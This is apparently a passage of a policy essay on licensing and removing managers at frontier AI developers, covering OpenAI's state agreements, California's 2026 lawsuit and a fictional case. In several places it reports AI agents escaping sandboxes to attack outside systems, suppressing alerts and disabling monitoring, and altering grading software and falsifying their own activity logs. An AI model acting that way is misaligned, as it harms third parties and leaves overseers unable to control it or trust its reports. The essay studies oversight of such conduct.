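The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding documents, evaluating models, and requiring companies to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing a model from the EU would be expensive for any large developer, but the company could still train models in California and sell them elsewhere. The Act also mostly exempts research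 and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would have trouble using it to respond to an accident like the one at OpenAI, which involved experimental models.

The Act doesn't test managers either. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, comes closest. Companies that sign it agree to assign responsibility for serious risks at every level, give enough resources to the people responsible, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. Assigning responsibility this way resembles the statements of responsibilities that British banks must file for their senior managers, except that under the code no regulator approves the managers. If a company offers commitments, the Commission can also make them binding. A developer that wanted to keep a model on the European market could offer a change in management this way, much as Tokyo Electric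 offered safety commitments in return for permission to restart its reactors.

### The OpenAI agreements

Two agreements with OpenAI are the closest any government has come to setting governance conditions for a frontier AI developer. They were possible because state attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI began as one, incorporating as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

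OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its business. After pressure from Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. In October 2025, the two attorneys general agreed not to object. Jennings issued a statement listing OpenAI's commitments, and Bonta signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

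| Subject | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them, as long as it keeps a special class of shares | The nonprofit alone appoints the directors and can remove them |
| Safety decisions | The for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Same rule |
| Safety and Security Committee | Belongs to the nonprofit; has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety actions; can halt releases | Belongs to the nonprofit; can halt releases |
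| Committee chair | Zico Kolter at first; the chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but can observe the company's board meetings | Same arrangement |
| Separate directors | Within a year, one more current nonprofit director must serve only on the nonprofit's board | Within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including the chair, must not serve on the company's board |
| Independent directors | A majority of the company's board, as judged by that board | No such term in the announcement |
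| Meetings with the attorney general | Nonprofit directors twice a year; the company's senior members every quarter | No such term in the announcement |
| Notice to the attorney general | 21 days before the nonprofit consents to certain changes in control, mission, share rights or headquarters; advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | Advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance |

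The terms resemble license conditions, since OpenAI accepted them in return for official consent. But that consent was for a single transaction. The NRC can change or revoke a reactor's license as long as the plant runs, whereas the attorneys general lost much of their leverage once OpenAI completed the restructuring.

The agreements also give neither state a say in appointments. California's memorandum names Kolter as the committee's first chair but gives Bonta no veto over his successor. OpenAI could appoint a new chief executive without giving California 21 days' notice, because the notice requirement doesn't cover appointments. The company's board decides whether its directors are independent enough.

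The nonprofit's power to remove the company's directors is a weaker check than it sounds, because most of the people who hold it are those same directors. As of September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had recently added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. It had not yet named the second nonprofit-only director, with about a month left before the deadline.

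The Safety and Security Committee appears to have used its powers. In 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. He was describing his own committee's work, but he was under oath.

Those delays concerned models that OpenAI was preparing to release. The committee's authority also covers safety practices during development, so it could probably have demanded better sandboxes. It is unclear whether anyone told it about the warnings in May and June. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff of their own to oversee the company. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the attack. This is awkward because a thorough investigation would also have to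 examine whether the committee itself had done enough.

CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported unanswered questions about how OpenAI's nonprofit would stay independent. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) described the outcome as contrary to the charity's mission but much better than the original plan. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations asked Bonta to revisit the deal because of evidence from Musk's lawsuit, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta can't cancel the deal on his own, because the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

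### What an attorney general could do about a breach

The memorandum sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. It sets no penalty for a breach and doesn't let the state remove anyone. If OpenAI missed the deadline for the second nonprofit-only director, Bonta could ask a judge to order it to appoint one, but OpenAI would still choose the person.

A more serious breach might let him challenge the restructuring itself. His promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his other rights. If OpenAI had hidden something important about its safety practices, he could argue that the promise no longer bound him. But investors have held shares in the new company since October 2025, so a judge would probably look for a remedy that let them keep those shares.

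California law allows something close to a removal order. Under section 5223 of its Corporations Code, the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director of a nonprofit public benefit corporation for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty. The court can also bar that person from reelection. This power clearly covers charities incorporated in California, but OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and courts usually apply the law of a corporation's home state to disputes about its directors. The memorandum also describes the directors' duties under Delaware law. Bonta might have to rely on his broader authority over charitable assets in California, which OpenAI would contest.

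Delaware's statute on removing directors is narrower. The Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, can remove a director who has been convicted of a felony connected with the job or whom a court has already found disloyal to the corporation. It must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm. The statute lets the corporation or one of its stockholders or members apply, but does not mention the attorney general. Attorney General Jennings can sue a charity's directors for breaching their duties, but to have them removed she would have to argue that the court's general powers over charities allow it. She can also ask the court to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers, though that would be an extreme response to an inadequate sandbox.

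Incompetence alone would rarely be enough in Delaware, where courts treat poor oversight as disloyalty only when directors knowingly failed in their duty, for example by ignoring clear warnings. This is difficult to prove, but in 2021 the Court of Chancery let shareholders proceed with a claim that Boeing's directors had failed to monitor the safety of its aircraft before two fatal 737 MAX crashes. The directors settled, and the terms included adding a board member with expertise in fields such as aviation or product safety. A similar claim against OpenAI's directors would depend heavily on whether anyone told them what the agents were doing in May and June.

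Even a successful removal would affect the managers only indirectly. A nonprofit director removed by a court would not automatically lose a seat on the company's board or a job as an executive. The remaining nonprofit directors would have to replace members of the company's board, and the board would then have to replace the executives. Either group could choose not to make these changes.

### Delaware's subpoena and California's lawsuit

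In November 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Jennings's department had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a year after approving the company's restructuring. A subpoena is a demand for information and doesn't mean the state has found a breach.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. On November 16, he sued the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

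The first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which California law defines as something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Neither claim is brought under SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices can let the state rely on violations of other laws.

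Some of the allegations bear directly on OpenAI's integrity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. If a court accepted the state's account, it would be finding the kind of behavior that the NRC counts against a licensee's character.

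The most striking allegation is that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The higher figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The gap would be strong evidence of dishonesty if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a full list, but weaker evidence if the other incidents were minor or the company was still investigating them. OpenAI has also volunteered some embarrassing facts, including an October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The state now cites this disclosure against it.

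Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and abate the nuisance. At a press conference, he said the order should require the company to test and develop its models safely. Such an order could halt some of OpenAI's tests until the company had better safeguards, which would work like a suspension with a restart condition. The state is also asking for restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

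The penalties could be trivial or substantial, depending on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. That is small for a company worth about $500 billion, a value implied by the nonprofit's 26 percent stake, which was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. Courts may instead count misleading statements or the people who saw them, which could produce a far larger sum. Surrendering profits might also cost the defendants much more than the penalties.

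Neither Bonta's public statements nor the press accounts of the lawsuit mention replacing a manager. This is a little surprising, because he blames the attack on OpenAI's culture, and the same managers would remain responsible for it. He may have thought a judge would more readily order safer sandboxes than new executives. In a separate lawsuit over harm to the public, the Florida Attorney General wants the court to hold Altman personally liable for what the state calls "reckless and willful conduct". A judgment against Altman could cost him money, but would not by itself make him leave his job.

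As a more drastic remedy, the Unfair Competition Law lets a court appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of a business or its property under the court's supervision, if that is necessary to stop the unlawful practice. A receiver could displace OpenAI's managers without the state having to prove that any of them was unfit. But judges are usually reluctant to put a receiver in charge of a healthy company, and few candidates would know how to run a frontier AI developer.

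California also has financial reasons to be careful, since a long shutdown could hurt the state as well as the company. The Los Angeles Times cited an August report that the AI industry had brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, this money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. The 2025 memorandum also emphasizes jobs and tax revenue, and in it OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California.

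OpenAI may have reason to settle, too. It reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and investors may hesitate while a state is asking a court to restrict how it develops its products. In a settlement, the company could accept terms on its management that a judge might be unwilling to impose, as Facebook did with the FTC. No court has yet ruled on California's allegations.

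## How a management condition would work for AI developers

No American law makes frontier AI development a licensed activity, so California has to ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models. Several proposals would require a license, and most of them would give executives new duties or expose them to new penalties. Fewer would test whether a particular person is fit to run the company.

### What the proposals ask of executives

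The case for licensing predates the incidents of 2026. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that a released model can spread quickly. They wanted safety standards and suggested licensing as one way to enforce them. Those standards mainly covered how developers assess and release models, and had little to do with who manages the company.

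Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) proposes requiring every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States. She modeled the plan partly on national bank charters. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Each company would have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, and the board would include a technical safety specialist. Charters would need reapproval every ten years.

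Broadband Breakfast's account of the framework lists no fitness test for executives. One could be added when Jayapal turns the framework into a bill. Regulators who charter a national bank consider whether its proposed managers are competent, so a bill that closely copied that system would include such a test.

The quarterly certificates would partly serve as an integrity test. But to convict an executive of perjury, a prosecutor must prove that the executive knew the certificate was false, and a chief executive who never asks about the tests can sign a false certificate without knowing it. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal adds that executives could face criminal consequences for "reckless or repeated offenses", which would cover more of this willful ignorance.

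A management condition would be awkward under her plan because Congress itself would approve any company worth $1 billion or more, while a new federal authority would charter the smaller ones. An agency must give reasons that a court can review, but a senator can vote against a charter because he dislikes the chief executive, without having to justify his vote in court. If Congress instead granted a charter on condition that a named executive leave, the executive could argue that the condition was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person without a trial, which the Constitution forbids.

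Sanders and Casar's September 2026 bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, goes further. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would then need federal authorization to develop or distribute qualifying models, and could lose it. Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

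The sponsors' summary contains no fitness test, and prison and dissolution are poor substitutes because neither helps a regulator who merely thinks that a research director is careless. The new department could presumably suspend a company's authorization and indicate that new managers would help restore it, but that would be an inferred power, which the company could challenge under *Loper Bright*. The bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

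In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. The body could adopt FINRA's list of disqualifying events or copy only its structure. The list would be easy to apply, but it would exclude few people because the AI industry has so little history of enforcement.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models. Their argument suits a fitness test best, although they don't propose one either. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.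 Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on something like a company's yearly spending on AI research. They also note that some risks, such as an insider sabotaging safety systems, concern the company as a whole rather than any one model. They leave open what the law should require of the companies it covers.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to individual responsibility. It proposes that a named person be responsible for each consequential decision, with a written record of who challenged it beforehand. Each developer would also have an independent internal supervisor with the power to halt certain actions, and would publish how long it took to build each system and how long outsiders took to check it. None of these three measures tests anyone's fitness, but the decision records would be very useful to a regulator that had a fitness test, because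 they would show who had decided what.

### An invented case

Suppose Congress has passed a licensing law that covers any company spending more than a set amount on AI research each year. One such company, the fictional Larkfield AI, tests its agents' hacking abilities in a sandbox.

On March 3 an engineer reports that some agents have reached an outside server. On March 5 the head of testing asks for a two-week stop. The research director refuses because it would delay a release. The chief executive, copied on the messages, writes "agree, keep going". On March 21 the agents break into a company that runs payroll for hospitals, and 9,000 nurses and porters get paid late. The repairs cost $30 million. Larkfield reports the attack within three days, as its license requires, but the research director signs a statement that nobody had seen any warning. The regulator suspends all tests of networked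 agents, and in April its investigators find the engineer's message.

The regulator now drafts a restart condition:

1. **Posts.** The condition covers the chief executive, the research director and anyone else with authority to stop a test. It also covers anyone who does the work of those posts under another title.
2. **Finding.** Before the regulator requires a person to leave one of these posts, it must find that he or she ignored a serious warning without a good reason, or knowingly gave the regulator false information that mattered.
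3. **Standard.** The regulator then asks whether it has reasonable assurance that the person will stop dangerous work when the rules require it, and will tell the regulator the truth.
4. **Evidence.** The regulator relies on messages, decision records, interviews and logs from systems that the agents could not alter. It gives the evidence to the company and to the person.
5. **Hearing.** The person gives up control of agent testing at once. He or she can demand a hearing within 30 days before a judge who had no part in the investigation, and the judge must decide within another 60.
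6. **Interim manager.** Larkfield appoints a temporary replacement within five days. That person may serve for 12 weeks without approval and controls the staff and money for agent testing.
7. **Work that may continue.** Larkfield may keep serving its released models, fix security faults and test agents on computers with no outside connection. It may not run agents that can reach a network, or train a model to be better at hacking.
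8. **End.** The suspension ends when the regulator accepts a successor or the judge clears the person, and an outside team has watched Larkfield stop a test on command. The restrictions on individuals lapse after a year unless the regulator makes new findings.

The rule about logs draws on the attack on Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, during the attack, agents altered the software that graded them and falsified records of their own activity. A regulator that relied on an agent's account of its managers' instructions could therefore remove the wrong person.

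### Who would have to leave

Larkfield's directors may well blame the head of testing, since her department ran the agents. Under the draft, this would not help them, because she asked for the tests to stop and had no authority to stop them herself. The research director had that authority and signed the false statement, so both parts of the finding apply to him.

The chief executive's case is harder to judge. She wrote three words on a message she may barely have read, and there is no evidence that she knew about the false statement. If she gets several hundred messages a day, a judge might think her answer careless but forgivable. But if she had set the release date and made it known that she wouldn't accept delays, the research director was doing what she wanted, and removing only him would leave the cause in place. The regulator would have to investigate how she set the schedule as well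 as what she wrote on March 5.

A decision record of the kind Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend would help here by showing who had heard the objection and what reason they gave for overruling it. They also want the review to judge the decision rather than its outcome. Otherwise managers will behave like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. They insist that a company must not be able to erase the trail by replacing the named person. A regulator that closes its file after a quick resignation would let the company do this.

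Removing the chief executive might also change less than it would at a utility or an airline. Some technology founders control their companies through shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta. If Larkfield's chief executive had similar control, she could leave her post and still choose the directors who appoint her successor, and she could informally instruct that person. The clause on people who do the work under another title would cover her instructions to the successor but not her use of her votes to choose directors.

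The regulator could ask the founder to hand her votes to a trustee for as long as the restriction lasts. The Defense Department already accepts a similar arrangement, in which foreign owners of contractors that do classified work transfer their voting rights to approved American citizens. A founder would fight this harder than a foreign investor, since she would be giving up control of her own company. The statute would need to authorize the transfer explicitly, because a power to set conditions on testing is a weak basis for taking away someone's votes. The problem takes a different form at OpenAI, where the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, so no single executive can choose the board.

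### What counts as operating

The NRC could remove the danger of running a reactor by keeping it shut, and an airline without permission to fly stays on the ground. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, does at least three separate things: it trains models, uses them inside the company, and releases them to customers. Any one of these can cause harm even when the other two are stopped.

A license covering only release would have missed both Larkfield's accident and the attack on Hugging Face. But extending it to all internal use would make it very broad. Developers use agents to write much of their own software and to look for security faults, so a complete ban could stop the repairs the regulator wants. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short list of actions that a supervisor could stop: training with more than a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated capability level,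 and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. The draft is narrower still, because the evidence against Larkfield concerns only agents that can reach a network.

Even a short list is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computing used to produce artificial training data should count toward a threshold, and what happens when a training run fails and has to restart. They also describe a model that discovers a better design for its successor, which then needs so little computing that it falls under the threshold. Larkfield's lawyers would look for gaps like these. The regulator could instead define the forbidden training by its purpose, but then it would need someone inside the company to say what the purpose was, because from outside, computers training a model look much like computers answering customers.

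The partial suspension would also put less pressure on Larkfield than the NRC put on GPU. Unit 1 earned nothing while it was shut, but Larkfield's released models would keep bringing in money, so it could afford to wait for the judge's decision before replacing anyone. This is fairer to the research director, whose employer has less reason to dismiss him in the first week. But it may also lead Larkfield to tolerate the suspension, especially if it can improve its models in ways that the condition doesn't forbid. The pressure would then come mainly from rivals, who could keep testing during the suspension.

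### Judging managers without an agreed standard

At Three Mile Island, the limit on leaks was one gallon a minute, and anyone who understood the test could see whether the operators had obeyed it. There is no comparable agreed limit for AI agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025 that even the nature of dangerous properties in a model "remains murky and contested". There have been more incidents to learn from since then, but they don't amount to a standard, and people still disagree about what a careful developer would have done.

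This makes integrity easier to judge than competence. The research director's statement was false whatever one thinks about AI safety, but his decision on March 5 is much more open to argument. Suppose Larkfield gets 200 warnings like the engineer's every year and four of them, or 2 percent, turn out to be serious. A two-week stop costs $2 million. If a serious incident typically costs $30 million, the expected saving from a stop is 2 percent of that, or $600,000, and refusing to stop looks reasonable. If it might cost $1 billion, the expected saving is $20 million, and refusing looks reckless. The judge would have to decide which figure a competent research director should have had in mind, given only what the director knew at the time.

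The regulator's argument is stronger than it looks from the arithmetic, because someone could have read the server's logs in an afternoon, without stopping work for two weeks. The research director would be easier to defend if he had ordered that check and it had missed the problem, since regulators can prove that a manager never looked at a risk but often cannot prove that he weighed it wrongly.

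A regulator without general standards can also hold a company to its own written commitments. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have each developer state in advance which reviews it must finish before each major step. If Larkfield had promised to investigate every escape before continuing, the research director broke that promise, and the regulator doesn't need to decide how dangerous the escape looked. But companies would soon learn to promise less. California may offer a solution. Its governor's recommendations of November 2026 include baseline state standards that all AI companies must follow, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Until such standards exist, a finding of incompetence that doesn't rest on a broken rule would be vulnerable on appeal.

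### Finding a successor

When Philadelphia Electric needed new managers for Peach Bottom, it could recruit from other utilities and the nuclear navy. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies are developing frontier AI. If the regulator required Larkfield's new research director to have run frontier research for several years, almost every candidate would work for Larkfield or one of its rivals.

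A fitness test based on years of experience would benefit the largest companies most. They can afford to hire each other's executives and can promote experienced staff, while a new company would have trouble finding anyone who qualified. Critics of licensing often warn that it protects established firms from competition, and this test would have that effect. A spending threshold would reduce the problem by exempting small companies, but it would also exempt one that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. The regulator could reduce the problem further by requiring different experience for different posts. The research director needs to understand frontier models, while the person with authority to stop a test needs to recognize warning signs and withstand pressure, and might have learned to do that at a chemical plant or an air traffic control center.

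The interim manager will probably be the research director's deputy, since nobody else could take over in five days, and he may have agreed with the decision to continue. The draft limits that risk by keeping networked tests suspended while he is in charge. His main job is to preserve evidence, keep the permitted work safe and retain the staff who know how the systems work. British banks manage with a similar 12-week rule, although they can usually find a successor in a much larger industry.

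### Political favor

A regulator might reach the right decision about the research director and still have to back down if he had powerful friends. In November 2026, Nvidia, which makes the chips most developers use, lost and then regained its chief executive, Jensen Huang. No regulator had ordered him out, and the matter was unrelated to licensing or AI safety, but it showed how quickly political support can affect who runs a company the government cares about.

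Huang's resignation became public on November 12, after he acknowledged being unfaithful to his wife, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia reinstates Huang as CEO, shares surge*. The New York Times had reported a relationship with a former executive of a Singapore company, whom US intelligence officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denied the allegation. On November 17 Nvidia's chairman said the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but it reinstated him less than a week later.

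Mint's *Nvidia Board decided to reinstate Jensen Huang on Sunday*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a decision reached within hours. President Trump took part in the deliberations, but the interim chief executive did not. Trump, a close ally of Huang, said that he had personally lobbied the board and that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Although its own investigation had not finished, the board said it was satisfied about Huang's "candor and ability to lead", which is close to the NRC's test of integrity and competence. It also cited advice from senior officials that his return posed no risk to national security.

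Besides political pressure, the board faced pressure from investors, who wanted Huang back. Nvidia's shares rose by about 30 percent on the news. Some candidates to replace him had also withdrawn. Dan Ives, an analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, thought the board "had no choice". It is therefore unclear whether the board would have made the same decision without Trump's intervention. Presidential pressure that can help reverse a resignation in a weekend could presumably also help cause one.

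Opponents of federal AI regulation have raised a related concern about the Sanders-Casar bill. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that a cabinet-level department with power over which advanced systems may proceed could become politicized. This is a fair objection to giving such a department a vague power over managers, but a weaker one to a condition like Larkfield's. Under that condition, an official who wanted to remove a political opponent would need evidence that the opponent had ignored a warning or lied, and would then have to persuade a judge.

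The draft offers much less protection against favoritism. If the White House asked the regulator to clear the research director, he would have no reason to appeal, and neither would Larkfield. The law should therefore require the regulator to publish its reasons whenever it relaxes a condition, and let someone else, most obviously the hacked payroll company, challenge them. The challengers at Three Mile Island lost, but they made the NRC explain in public why it trusted GPU's managers.

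### Could the company leave?

An AI developer can copy its models to a data center abroad in an afternoon, and its customers may not notice. A utility cannot move its reactor to another country, and an airline that moves its headquarters still needs permission to fly where its passengers are.

Larkfield would still find it hard to escape altogether. It would need enough advanced chips in the new country, and the American government can restrict their export. Many of its researchers might not want to move. If the license covered sales as well as development, Larkfield would also lose its American customers unless the regulator accepted its managers. Jayapal's charter would work this way, since a company would need one to do business in the United States.

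Controlling sales does little to control tests, however. Agents that escape from a sandbox abroad can attack a payroll company in Ohio as easily as agents in California can. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements for this reason, along with export controls. Without an agreement, a very strict condition could push dangerous tests to a country where nobody inspects them. A ban on a whole line of research carries more of this risk than a requirement to replace one executive, because a company would rarely move abroad to save one person's job, unless that person was the founder.

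The research director could also resign and join another American developer the next day, because the condition applies only to Larkfield's license. To prevent this, an AI regulator would need a power like the NRC's to restrict individuals directly, at least those who lie to it.

### How the draft fares in court

Larkfield's lawyers would begin with the statute. If it expressly allowed conditions about senior managers, the regulator could cite that provision. If it allowed only conditions "necessary for safety", the lawyers would argue that Congress expressly let bank regulators remove executives and would have been as explicit here if it had wanted to allow conditions about managers. None of the current proposals clearly settles this point, though their sponsors could do so in a sentence.

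A court would probably uphold the regulator's case against the research director. The facts bear on safety because the regulator can't oversee tests if the reports it receives about them are false. He and the company both get the evidence and a hearing. He loses control of the tests before that hearing, but the engineer's message contradicts his signed statement in writing, and the maximum wait of 90 days matches the one the Supreme Court accepted in *Mallen*. Unlike this case, *Mallen* involved an indictment, so a judge might want Larkfield's regulator to move faster.

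The regulator should also consider what Larkfield has changed since March. If the company has given the head of testing authority to stop tests on her own, the chief executive's carelessness matters less than it did. One weakness of the draft is that it does not cover reporting lines. The accident happened partly because the person who saw the danger needed permission from the person who wanted the release. A clause separating the two roles would be simple to add.

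The hardest question for the regulator is why a milder measure would not be enough. The regulator would have to consider what fines, limits on testing, an outside monitor or a stronger safety officer could achieve.

### Alternatives to replacing managers

Fines are the simplest option, but the amounts in current laws and proposals are small for companies of this size. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a bill in Congress with a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, the same as the maximum in California's SB 53. If Larkfield earns $20 billion a year, it takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. A much larger fine might persuade the board to replace the research director on its own initiative. But the shareholders would pay the fine, and the director might keep his job without changing his habits.

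Limits on activity deal with the danger more directly. A regulator can stop the tests without deciding whether anyone is to blame, so limits are the best first response to an accident. Under California's recommendations, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap how far companies use AI to develop its successors. Jayapal would let federal inspectors trigger a company's shutdown system by direct order.

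Anthropic prefers a much narrower power. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* describes a bill that Anthropic has drafted, which would let a federal court halt a model only over an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. A high threshold guards against officials who would halt models on a whim. But Larkfield's accident cost $30 million and injured nobody, so the government would have to prove that the next one would probably be far worse, and it might not be able to prove that before the accident happened.

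Limits also have to end at some point, and the same managers would then run the tests again, though an outside monitor could watch them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and the White House accord also provides for outside auditors, according to Alaska Native News' *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’*. Rosenbacke and colleagues think such evaluators are too weak because they can inspect and warn but not stop anything. They want a pooled fund to pay supervisors, so that no developer pays its own, and a written procedure for taking a concern from a senior manager to the board and then to an independent body.

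A monitor with these powers might have prevented Larkfield's accident, because the engineer's report would have reached someone with no stake in the release date. But a monitor also has to use its powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Switzerland's financial regulator, which had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, yet never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. A monitor also sees only part of what goes on, and if the research director lies to the regulator, he may well lie to the monitor too.

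A safety officer with the power to stop work would know the company better. Toyota gives a similar power to every worker on its production lines, who can pull a cord to stop the line, and nobody may punish them for it. Jayapal's independent chief safety officer would report to the board, though Broadband Breakfast doesn't mention a power to stop tests. At Larkfield, the obvious candidate is the head of testing, who had already recognized the danger. The board would have to protect her pay and job from the chief executive, but a founder who controls the board could undo that protection.

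This would probably be enough for the chief executive. She was careless about one message, and a safety officer who didn't need her agreement would have stopped the tests anyway. A court looking for the least intrusive measure could reasonably refuse to remove her. But a monitor, a safety officer and a regulator all depend on what the research director tells them, and a larger fine or a longer suspension wouldn't make his next report more reliable, so the regulator would have a much stronger case for insisting that he leave his post.
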